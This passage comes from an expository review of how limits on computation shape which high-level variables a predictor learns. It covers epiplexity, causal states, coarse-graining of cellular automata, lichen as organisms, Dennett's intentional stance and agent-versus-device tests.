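Gliders exist in the automaton's output, but a learner may also need methods that the generating program never uses, because predicting data can be harder than producing them. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. A reader has to work out the culprit's name from the evidence in order to predict it, while the writer could have chosen the culprit first.

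One simple experiment used four ticks of rule 30 on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, which is the best possible. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2^h ways to fill in the missing cells. Epiplexity also rose with h, even though the program that made the data only had to run the rule and delete some cells.

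In an easier version, the data were sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A random table set the probability of each symbol given the one before, and the network could see part of the table. The best strategy was to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence. The network's final losses matched what this strategy would achieve. Epiplexity was higher when the table was partly hidden than when it was fully visible or fully hidden, because the network had to learn both to use the table and to estimate the missing probabilities.

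Chess is a larger example. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of weights. According to Finzi and colleagues, it learned openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. These values aren't in the rules, but they help a player who can't search to the end of the game.

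A learner may extract statistics rather than objects from a chaotic system. The Lorenz system, a set of three equations from the study of weather, magnifies tiny differences in its starting state until its exact future is unpredictable. Its states still settle into a butterfly-shaped region. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that knowing the starting state made almost no difference to the loss. The model learned a reasonable approximation of the butterfly shape. This macro-level description is a distribution over states and contains nothing like a glider or an agent.

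### Natural data

The automaton experiment is unusual because a learner with enough computing time can find the exact rule. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will almost always reveal more structure, unless the budget is extraordinarily large. On this view, today's AI systems are still in the range where more computation produces models that are both better and longer.

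They compared text from the web, records of chess games and small images, using five billion tokens (characters of text or pixels) of each and networks with up to 160 million weights. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Images had the most information overall but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail about individual pixels. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three.

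They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. For a trillion tokens of text and networks of unlimited size, the formula gives an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, with about 2.7 trillion bits left unpredicted. This epiplexity is more than 500,000 times Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits for a program containing the laws of physics. It comes from the quick estimation method, so it may be several times too high, but even a much lower figure would far exceed Hutter's.

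Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a network learned anything useful for a particular task, but their chess experiments offer some evidence of a connection. Networks given the final board before the moves had to infer how the game had reached that position, and they had higher epiplexity than networks given the moves first. After further training on new tasks, the two groups were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first networks were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

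Later work has mostly used epiplexity to choose training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) predicts which data will raise epiplexity most, trains on those data, and rewards a generator for producing more like them. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that generate artificial training data. Across 26 of these programs, higher epiplexity correlated with better predictions of Wikipedia text after further training (rank correlation 0.64). The final loss on the artificial data showed no such relationship. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating epiplexity gives a quick-to-compute signal that a network could use to improve its internal representations directly.

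These results support the idea that epiplexity measures something reusable, but they don't show what that something is. A network could reuse grammar, arithmetic or a method for copying text without having variables for objects or agents.

### Learning as a way to save time

A model can save time while it runs, as a glider catalogue does, or it can shorten a system's search for a solution. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) studies the second kind of saving for tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. Universal search can solve any such task eventually, and Solomonoff's idea of building on earlier solutions can speed it up.

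Achille and Soatto's main theorem says that the largest possible speed-up from past data satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where h is the solution, D is the past data and I(h : D) is the information they share. This is roughly the number of bits by which knowing D shortens the shortest description of h. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch and 70 bits given the data, the two share 30 bits, and learning from the data can make the search about a billion times faster.

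A second theorem shows that a solver with unlimited computing time can find the best answer by brute force, without learning anything. For example, to prove a mathematical statement, it can try every possible proof in turn. A solver that minimises time must learn at least as many bits from past data as the logarithm of its speed-up. Achille and Soatto warn that very large systems could therefore score well on benchmarks through exhaustive search, with less and less insight. The threshold in the rule 54 experiment is a small example of extra computation making learned structure unnecessary.

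The theorem gives the number of shared bits but not what they describe, which might be objects, a proof technique or a list of answers. It also doesn't cover everything a world model must do. Achille and Soatto exclude tasks in which the solver must learn from data what counts as a good answer, but a system that predicts a film has to learn the film's regularities as well as search quickly.

Achille and Soatto's results seem at first to conflict with those of Finzi and colleagues on simple rules. Achille and Soatto prove that log₂(speed-up) can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the data. They conclude that learning helps most when this process is complex. They also argue that the process behind human text must be effectively unlimited in complexity, because otherwise the benefits of more training data would level off. Finzi and colleagues find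 that a learner can also extract a great deal from very simple processes.

Counting running time largely resolves the conflict. A catalogue of gliders might be 50,000 bits long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no more than a few hundred bits if a short program can derive it from the automaton's rule. Achille and Soatto's bound uses this smaller figure because Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time the derivation takes. Even a process with a complexity of 100 bits could allow a speed-up of up to 2^100, so the bound allows a great deal of learning from simple rules. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, storing the rule is almost as good as storing the catalogue, but only the stored catalogue is useful to a system that has to make a prediction before it could finish deriving the catalogue.

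## Which coarse-grained variables does a limit on running cost select?

A time limit can rule out a micro-level model without determining what should replace it. A summary of a Game of Life board might list its gliders, count the filled cells in each region, or record only whether anything is still moving. All of these take less computing time to update than the full board, but they help answer different questions.

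State space compression is a framework for choosing among such summaries. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, set it out in a revision of a report they first released in 2014. The problem supplies a detailed state, x, and the laws by which x changes. It also supplies an observable, which is the quantity someone wants to predict, along with a measure of error and a weight for each future moment. The modeller then chooses a space of summary states, y, and three maps:

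- π turns the detailed state at the start into a summary state.
- φ moves the summary state forward in time.
- ρ turns the summary state into a prediction of the observable.

The model reads the detailed state only once, at the start. After that, φ's only input is the summary, so a good summary has to include whatever its own future values depend on.

The best choice minimises

K = κ × (computing cost) + α × (prediction error).

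The total computation includes one use of π, which may include measuring x, and repeated uses of φ and ρ. The weights κ and α set how much error the modeller will accept to save a given amount of computation. The modeller could instead cap the computation and minimise the error, which would work like a time budget.

This resembles the earlier sum of program length, unpredicted bits and a penalty for running time. Wolpert and colleagues compare the computation needed for π to the length of a program, the computation needed to run the other maps to its running time, and the error to the extra information needed to correct its output. The comparison is loose because they don't fix how computation is measured. If the modeller counts only running time, a giant lookup table could score best, as it does under a strong speed penalty.

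Some older definitions of a good summary required only that it evolve by its own rule. A summary that assigns the same value to every state passes that test because its value never changes. It normally scores poorly under state space compression because it is useless for prediction. The exception is pure noise, which no summary can predict, so the constant summary is as accurate as any other and requires no computation.

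### A flock of birds

Wolpert and colleagues illustrate the framework with a flock of N birds. The detailed state is the position and velocity of every bird, which takes 6N numbers, or 6,000 for a flock of 1,000. The observable is the flock's centre of mass. They suggest a summary of 15 numbers: three for the centre of mass, three for the flock's total momentum and nine for an ellipsoid fitted to its shape. They assume, but do not show, that these numbers are enough to predict their own future values.

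Whether they are enough depends on how the birds behave. Suppose that all the birds weigh the same, and that each second every bird moves its velocity a tenth of the way towards the flock's average. Fast birds slow down and slow birds speed up by amounts that cancel exactly, so the average velocity stays constant and the centre of mass moves in a straight line. Its position and velocity, six numbers in all, are enough to predict its path perfectly without knowing the flock's shape.

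A different observable needs a different summary, even though the birds behave in the same way.

| Observable | Summary | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass | Its position and velocity | 6 |
| One marked bird's position | That bird's position and velocity, and the flock's average velocity | 9 |
| Width of the flock in one direction | Variance of the birds' positions, variance of their velocities, and the covariance of the two | 3 |
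| Every bird's position | Every bird's position and velocity | 6,000 |

The flock's location, which is essential for predicting the centre of mass, is useless for predicting its width. Nor does any single summary in the table short of the full state serve all four purposes. (This dependence on the observable is one reason a system trained for unfamiliar purposes might use unfamiliar concepts.)

If the birds instead copied only their nearest neighbours, their changes in velocity would no longer have to cancel, and the path of the centre of mass could depend on the flock's shape. The marked bird would also be harder to predict, because its future would depend on its neighbours, then on their neighbours, and eventually on most of the flock. A modeller with little computing time might do better to track the bird and a few others and accept some error.

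### Causal states

Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, criticise the 2014 version of the framework, arguing that earlier work had already solved much of this problem. They favour causal states, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

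Suppose a source produces 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 1 it is always 0. Only the last symbol matters for the future, so the infinitely many possible pasts fall into two causal states. In the long run, the last symbol is 0 two thirds of the time and 1 a third of the time. The entropy of this split, about 0.92 bits, is the source's statistical complexity, which measures how much information a perfect predictor has to store.

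Causal states are the smallest summary that loses no predictive power. Crutchfield and colleagues say state space compression would select them if accuracy mattered a great deal and the amount of computation hardly mattered. For cases where some error is acceptable, they point to rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory for finding the best summary of a given size. Both approaches come with working algorithms. They say state space compression has no method for finding the best summary, and that its examples use summaries its proponents picked by hand. They challenge the proponents to show a case where state space compression succeeds and the existing frameworks fail.

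The 2015 version doesn't mention this critique, but it discusses causal states. Wolpert and colleagues say that the older approach has no obvious counterpart to the cost of running φ and doesn't let the modeller specify an observable. Crutchfield and colleagues can answer the point about observables, because the target of prediction can be a coarse-grained version of the future. They can answer the point about running cost less well, because statistical complexity and the costs in rate-distortion theory measure stored information, not computing time.

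That difference matters when time is limited. A secure pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit hidden state has a statistical complexity of at most 256 bits, and anyone who knew its causal state could predict every future bit. But working out the causal state from past output would mean breaking the generator, so a predictor with limited time can't use that state.

Causal states can also be very fine-grained. For someone who sees the whole Game of Life board and wants to predict all of it, two boards share a causal state only if they become identical at the next tick. An empty board and a board with one live cell share a causal state because the lone cell dies, but two boards that differ by a single distant glider do not. Causal states therefore don't favour gliders over cells here, and any reason to prefer gliders has to come from limits on computation or from predicting something less detailed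 than the whole board.

The critics are largely right that the framework lacks a method for finding the best description. Wolpert and colleagues wrote in their 2014 abstract that it "makes it possible to solve for" the best description, but in their 2015 abstract they called it a guide for doing so. They accept that the true optimum will often be very difficult to find and may be impossible to compute. They recommend shortcuts, such as fixing the size of the summary in advance or considering only simple kinds of map.

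### Coarser rules for cellular automata

For simple enough worlds, a computer can search for summaries exhaustively. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld did this for the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rules 30 and 54 from the previous section. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they were responding to a worry raised by Stephen Wolfram, who had proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting them is much faster than running them step by step. If nature is full of such systems, physics might seem hopeless. They replied that physicists rarely need every detail.

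They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map that turns each block into a single coarse cell. The map counts as a coarse-graining only if two procedures always give the same result:

1. Run the original rule for N ticks, then summarise the blocks.
2. Summarise the blocks, then run some coarser rule for one tick.

The test allows no errors. It is stricter than state space compression, which accepts a small error if it saves enough computation.

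*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, their longer paper of 2006, describes two ways of searching. In the first, they tried every way of sorting the possible block states into two groups, filled and empty. A block of four cells has 16 possible states, so there are 65,534 ways to sort them, excluding the two that put them all in one group. In the second, they started by merging two block states, then merged any others that this forced together. The search succeeded if it reached a consistent rule before all the states had merged.

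Between them, these searches found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the clearest examples is rule 146, whose output looks random. Its coarse-graining replaces each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is filled only if all three are filled. The coarse cells evolve by rule 128, under which a cell stays filled only if it and both its neighbours are filled. Every filled stretch therefore loses one cell from each end at every tick, so we can work out without running a simulation that a stretch of 101 coarse cells is gone after 51 ticks.

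The summary works even though it discards details with lasting effects. If one cell of rule 146 changes, the effects can spread along the row without limit, but they never alter the summary as long as the change doesn't complete or break up a full block. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish such details from those whose effects die out within a few ticks. A complicated rule can become a simple one only if the summary discards details with lasting effects.

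Another example, rule 184, is a simple model of traffic. A filled cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a coarser rule with three states, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The original rule has states only for cars and gaps, but a jam can last longer than any car stays in it, because cars leave at the front while others arrive at the back.

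### How much the 240 successes show

Many of the coarser rules reveal very little about the original system. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is as unpredictable in detail as a system can be. One of its coarse-grainings marks a block of five cells as filled if it is 01010 and as empty otherwise. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every coarse cell is empty after the first step. The coarse rule predicts this correctly and very quickly, but it predicts only the absence of one pattern. Another coarse-graining of rule 110 keeps 63 of the 64 possible states of a six-cell block, so it barely simplifies the system.

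*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search for two-state coarse rules to blocks of seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings. In 32 of them, the coarser rule makes every cell the same after one step, as in the 01010 example. One of the 32 is for rule 54, which has gliders that neural networks may have learned to exploit. In another 12, the coarser rule is 204, under which no cell ever changes. These 12 are more useful because each block has some property that never changes.

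Israeli and Goldenfeld found a richer case in an automaton with 14 states per cell that can imitate every other one-dimensional automaton. For one way of completing its rule, a coarse-graining keeps three kinds of persistent structure and discards the complicated activity around them. Predicting these structures requires no computation because they don't move.

The 16 rules on which both searches failed were 30, 45, 106, 154 and their equivalents. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Hudcová and Mikolov, 2021) reports that a 2015 search by Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera failed only on rules 30 and 45 and their equivalents. Hudcová and Mikolov tested whether one rule can imitate another by using blocks of cells in place of single cells. With blocks of up to 11 cells, rules 30 and 45 and their mirror images could not imitate any automaton with more than one state.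 Nobody has proved that larger blocks would fail too.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every rule has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. An elementary rule takes eight bits to write down. The table that describes how blocks of four cells evolve has 16,384 bits, but those eight bits generate all of it, so the table is full of regularities that can be used to summarize it. Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained about a third of the elementary rules. For randomly chosen tables of the same size, the success rate was about one in 16 million. Magiera and Dzwinel (*A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, 2014) also found that the share of rules with a coarser description rises strongly with block size. These results are good evidence that simple local rules tend to allow summaries, but the summaries may not be informative.

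A coarser rule doesn't necessarily save much time. With blocks of three cells, the summary has a third as many cells and needs a third as many ticks, so it takes a ninth as many updates. That would lower Levin complexity by only about three bits, because it counts the logarithm of running time. The savings are large when the coarser rule has a shortcut. In rule 128, for example, each run of 1s loses one cell at each end per tick, so a later state can be computed without simulating the ticks in between.

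A learner also has to find the summary. For blocks of seven cells, there are about 3 × 10^38 ways to sort the blocks into two groups. Song and Grochow managed the search on a laptop by abandoning a partial sorting as soon as it produced a contradiction. The number of comparisons could depend heavily on the order in which they considered the blocks. Checking one pair of rules took 1.35 million comparisons in one order, 241,000 in another, and only 60 with a lucky choice of starting block. State space compression counts the computation needed to run a summary but not the computation needed to discover it, so the summary it ranks first may be one that no practical learner would find.

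Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have summaries that are easy to predict. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is easy to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that many rules have several coarse-grainings. The system determines which summaries evolve by their own rules, and the person using them chooses among these.

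### Is a lichen an organism?

Biologists disagree about what counts as an organism, though organisms seem to be obvious candidates for high-level variables. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and algae or certain bacteria. The partners have separate genomes and can often live apart, but the lichen grows, reproduces and gets eaten as a unit. In *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016) propose that an organism is whatever variable best predicts, with a reasonable amount of computation, the quantity a scientist cares about.

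They tested the idea on a simulated population with two species of alga and two of fungus. An alga and a fungus that meet can form a lichen cell, and lichen cells grow into communities. The detailed model keeps 12 counts, one for each of the four free-living species, the four kinds of lichen cell and the four kinds of lichen community. One alga and one fungus reproduce faster on their own, but the other two species form the fitter lichen, so the faster pair spreads at first and later declines. The observables were the faster species' shares of the algal and fungal populations.

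Each summary variable was a weighted sum of the 12 counts. The variables followed the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of how populations compete with or feed on one another. Libby and colleagues fitted the weights to 100 simulated histories and measured the errors on 50 new ones.

The best variables were mostly odd mixtures of free-living species, lichen cells and communities. With three variables, two closely followed the faster alga and the faster fungus, and the third was a complicated blend. Over 500 time steps, a one-variable summary takes about 2,500 arithmetic operations and a five-variable summary takes about 69,000. The best number of variables fell from five to one as the penalty on computation increased. It was never four, because the fourth variable improved the predictions too little to justify the extra computation.

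Libby and colleagues then compared three conventional choices of organism: the free-living species, the lichen cells and the lichen communities. Each choice used four variables, so all three required the same amount of computation and the comparison depended only on accuracy.

- When all of them competed for the same resources, the free-living species gave the best predictions.
- When they had separate resources in equal amounts and there were no predators, all three choices did about equally well.
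- When the free-living species had less room to grow, the lichens did better.
- When the observable was the number of predators, lichen communities did best.

The predators in the simulation eat whole communities, and how many they eat depends on the size of the communities. A community is a useful variable for predicting the predators because they interact with it as a unit. Libby and colleagues suggest this as a general sign of a good candidate organism.

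Measurement also affects the choice. Lichen on a rock is visible to the naked eye, while free-living algae and fungi are microscopic and so harder to count. When accuracy has a low enough weight, including the free-living cells isn't worthwhile even if their counts are already available, because using the counts takes extra computation.

The study partly answers the complaint that state space compression lacked worked solutions, but it is limited evidence about objects. Libby and colleagues considered only weighted sums and one family of equations, and they expect that better summaries exist outside that class. They also discarded all information about location. Their variables are population sizes, so the study compares ways of counting organisms and doesn't test whether a model should track an individual lichen as an object with a location.

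### When objects are cheap variables

An object is a special kind of coarse variable. The blocks in Israeli and Goldenfeld's searches are fixed in place, so a moving glider passes from one block to the next, while a variable for the glider moves with it. Whether such a variable is worth having depends on some features of its world.

One is locality. In the Game of Life, a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours at each tick, so two gliders 100 cells apart can't influence each other for about 50 ticks, and a model can predict them separately until then. If two regions of 20 cells each don't interact, the model needs a table of about a million rows for each region to list what happens next. If every cell might affect every other, it needs a single table for all 40 cells, with about a trillion rows.

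A limit on computing time also favours persistent objects, because recognising an object takes computation that is worthwhile only if the object lasts. Suppose a program looks for gliders on a board of a million cells by checking every position for each of the 16 forms a glider can take. This takes about as much computation as running the rule for 16 ticks. If a lone glider then flies undisturbed for 400 ticks, the program avoids almost all the computation needed to simulate those ticks. If the glider hits something after ten ticks, simulating the cells would have taken less computation.

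Parts of the world also have to interact weakly, or at least through only a few quantities. The Earth's pull on the Sun, for example, depends almost entirely on the Earth's mass and the position of its centre. The effect of its exact shape scales with the square of the ratio of its radius to its distance from the Sun, which is about two parts in a billion. A model of the solar system can therefore ignore the oceans and mountains. Similarly, the number of predators depends on the sizes of the lichen communities and not on how their cells are arranged.

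These conditions can fail even where people see obvious objects. Wolpert and colleagues give the example of an economy in which the observable is total output. If people deal mainly with others in their own firm, a model might need only the state of each firm. If their decisions depend heavily on people outside it, the best variables might combine parts of several firms, or groups of individuals scattered across firms. Wolpert and colleagues compare the second case to quantum mechanics, where listing each particle's state separately can leave out the correlations between particles.

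Turbulent fluids violate all of these conditions to some degree. An eddy has no sharp boundary, constantly exchanges energy with the flow around it and with larger and smaller eddies, and often breaks up after turning over once or twice. By the time a model had identified an eddy and worked out its properties, there might be little left to predict.

Turbulence can still have useful coarse variables that aren't objects. Crutchfield and colleagues recall that physicists in the 1980s learned to reconstruct a fluid's behaviour from one or a few measured signals, and used this method to show that weak turbulence comes from deterministic chaos in a small number of variables. Those variables describe the state of the whole flow, not individual eddies. In stronger turbulence, engineers often need only averages, such as the drag on a wing or the flow through a pipe.

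The same fluid can contain both kinds of motion. A hurricane lasts for days and stays compact enough for forecasters to track its position and strength. A gust in the street may last only seconds, and a weather model with limited computing time does better to include it only as part of an average.

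## When is it cheaper to model something as an agent?

Someone using only physics would have to follow every atom in a woman's body and kitchen to predict that she is about to put the kettle on. Anyone who knows that she wants tea can predict this in a moment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this shortcut the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he explains that the predictor decides to treat a system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want. The predictor expects it to do whatever best serves those goals, given those beliefs.

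Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and has one compete with a human at making predictions. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and Mrs Gardner asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of details, such as the car slowing at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision with another vehicle.

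The Martian can predict people without using beliefs or desires, but Dennett thinks it would miss something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market would respond to nearly all of them the same way. "Ordering 500 shares" is therefore a useful coarse-graining of these actions, whether or not anyone adopts it.

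Modelling a system as an agent can fit its behaviour and still be useless. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent whose only desire is to stay where it is. But we already knew that it would stay there, so adding code for a belief and a desire reduces neither prediction errors nor computing time.

### Descriptions shorter than the data

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit, even if nobody ever finds it. One of his examples is an image of 900 dots with alternating black and white stripes and random errors. Suppose the stripes take 50 bits to describe. If 1% of the dots are wrong, specifying the errors takes about 73 more bits. If a quarter are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, and the total of 780 is still below the 900 bits needed to list every dot.

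Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that explains some of what Jones treats as noise. Both can make money by betting on what comes next. Suppose each bet wins or loses £1. Jones is right 80% of the time and needs one second per bet, while Brown is right 95% of the time and needs ten seconds. In ten seconds, Jones makes £6 and Brown makes £0.90, on average.

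So computing time affects which patterns are worth using, but not which are real in Dennett's sense. He thinks the same applies to beliefs and desires. Two accounts of what a person believes and wants could predict her behaviour about equally well over the years and still disagree about an important decision, and there might be no further fact that settles which is right.

Dennett's largest example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, with streams of gliders carrying its signals. Predicting its next move from the Game of Life's rule would take around 10^18 cell updates (a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand ticks). Someone who recognises the pattern as a chess player only has to look for a good move to make the prediction.

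Levin complexity adds only 60 bits for all those updates. The chess-level model might still be shorter, because it can leave out how the machine works. Suppose the exact simulation needs 100,000 bits for the chess program stored on the starting board. The chess-level model might need 5,000 bits for the rules of chess, a key for reading moves from the gliders and the assumption that the machine is trying to win. Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves. If three candidates remain, specifying each move takes about 1.6 bits, so the exact simulation becomes the shorter description only after about 60,000 moves.

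This calculation leaves out the time needed to find good moves. A predictor that knows a system's goal still has to work out how the system could reach it before it can predict what the system will do.

### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 32 by 32 cells, some of them walls. Wherever its owner puts it down, it takes the shortest path to its charger, choosing between equally short paths in a fixed way. The data are 1,000 of its moves, and every model receives the map and the robot's position for free. Four models compete:

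- **Constant planner.** It searches for the shortest path before every move. The search code takes 400 bits and the charger's location takes ten. A search covers about 1,000 cells at ten steps each, or 10,000 steps.
- **One-time planner.** It searches once, outwards from the charger, and stores the best move for every cell. This takes 50 more bits of code.
- **Habit table.** Its code already contains the best move for every cell. At two bits per cell, the table takes 2,048 bits, and the code to read it takes about 50.
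- **Script.** It moves sideways until it is level with the charger, then up or down. This takes 100 bits but gives the wrong answer near walls, for 10% of moves. Correcting the errors takes about 630 bits.

Looking up a move or following the script takes ten steps.

| Model | Steps | Code and errors (bits) | With Levin's time charge | With a budget of 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant planner | 10 million | 410 | 433 | excluded |
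| One-time planner | 20,000 | 460 | 474 | excluded |
| Habit table | 10,000 | 2,100 | 2,113 | 2,100 |
| Script | 10,000 | 730 | 743 | 730 |

The constant planner wins both when computing time is ignored and under Levin complexity. It is 1,000 times as slow as the habit table, but that adds only ten bits to its Levin complexity relative to the table's. With a budget of 15,000 steps, the script wins. If the record were longer than about 3,200 moves and the budget still left no time for a search, the habit table would beat the script, because the script's errors keep adding up.

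If the budget rises to 100,000 steps, the one-time planner wins. It spends its first 10,000 steps planning and then acts as a habit table.

Planning gets much slower as the world gets more complicated. If the robot also has to move boxes, each box multiplies the number of possible situations by about 1,000. With three boxes there are about a trillion. Searching through them all would add only 30 bits to the planner's Levin complexity, but it would exceed a budget of a billion steps. A complete habit table would take about two trillion bits, so it is no use either. The predictor could still use a script, a table covering only the situations that arise every day, or a planner that looks a few moves ahead.

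Prediction takes even more computation when the robot's goal is unknown. One method, inverse planning, is to plan for each possible goal and check which plan matches the robot's behaviour. If the charger could be in about 1,000 locations, even one search per location takes ten million steps.

### Testing for agency

Dennett gives no formula for deciding when the intentional stance is worth adopting. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines which beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour, but acknowledges that it can't yet rank them or identify the systems for which the stance is most useful.

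Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a test of whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. They call a system a device when it is described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when it is described by a goal that it pursues. They give each kind of description a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to compare how well the two kinds predict the observed behaviour.

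They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, and with four possible moves for each, there are about 10^14 possible devices. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took a best move, but sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the number of bits each kind of description needed to encode the triangle's moves, converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

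| Behaviour | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The result for the change of target depends on allowing agents to change their goals. For an agent with a single fixed goal, the same path takes 133 bits, and the device description takes fewer. The result also depends on the choice of devices. These devices couldn't detect their own location, so they couldn't store a route. A device with a habit table might need far fewer bits for a trip that the triangle made every day.

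The test also ignores the computing time that planning takes. In the run to the magenta balloon, the agent description is ahead by only ten bits. A logarithmic penalty on computing time would cancel that lead if planning took about 1,000 times as many steps as reacting.

Orseau and colleagues recognise that if a speed prior penalised devices for their running time but not agents for their planning time, everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal's description twice. This correction is crude, because a goal with a very short description can still require an enormous amount of planning. One of their examples is the policy network of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which reacts to the board without searching ahead. Describing the network takes a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. As with chess, a predictor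 with limited time would need stored knowledge of good moves as well as the goal.

When a simplicity prior ignores computing time, the distinction between agents and devices largely disappears. A planner is also a program that turns inputs into outputs, so a device description can contain one. Orseau and colleagues point out that, by the invariance theorem, including the planner lengthens the description by at most a fixed number of bits. A speed prior weakens this argument because the planner inside the device takes time to run.

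Even if the robot is best modelled as a planner, its behaviour may not reveal its goal. Suppose that in one model the robot wants to reach the charger and always picks the best move, while in another it wants to avoid the charger and always picks the worst. Both models predict the same path. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that, for any reasonable choice of language, such a reversed model is about as simple as the original. Counting computing time doesn't help, because the two models run the same search except for one changed sign.

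The paper also argues that a reasonable account of human goals is more complex than some degenerate accounts that fit the same behaviour. In one of these, the "planner" ignores its goal and reproduces the person's actions. A tight limit on computing time could favour this account even more if the planner looks up the actions in a stored table.

### People as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that predicts people's behaviour with scripts. A language model takes a record of someone's actions and writes about 30 short Python programs that might explain them. These can be as simple as "walk left until you hit a wall, then walk right". ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that best match the actions.

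Most of the experiments used a small grid with coloured blocks and six possible actions. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs for simulated agents. Some patrolled in a fixed pattern, and others planned routes to fetch blocks. Ten people also acted out their own versions of the ten behaviours. After watching 20 steps, ROTE had to predict the next ten. In a separate test, it had to predict which of 19 tools a simulated household robot would use next.

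The table compares ROTE with AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals by inverse planning, and with directly asking a language model for the next action. It gives each method's best result across three language models.

| Target | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents on the grid | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People on the grid | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
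| Household robot | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

This is weak evidence that scripts predict better than goals. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests, and with two of the language models it got no answers right. It may have been too demanding for these models, which had only 8 to 16 billion parameters. The grid tests also suited scripts, because the simulated agents ran short programs and the people were imitating them.

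Human predictors are a better comparison. Twenty-five people saw three extra examples of each behaviour, then watched the same kind of recordings and predicted the next five actions. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as they were. It did better on some repetitive behaviour, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which suggests that goals contain useful information that the scripts lacked.

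The results on running time are more convincing. ROTE is slow to make its first prediction because the language model has to write the programs. Each later prediction only requires running them, while AutoToM and direct prompting call the language model at every step, so ROTE needs far less computation over many steps. Its programs also still worked, although less accurately, when the same agent moved to a new map, where a table of moves for each cell of the old map would have been useless.

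Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs tended to predict better, and they interpret this as support for Occam's razor. However, their method already favoured short programs. They had told the language model to write short, fast code, and their prior for each program was the probability that the model assigned to it, which usually falls as a program gets longer.

### When people expect habits

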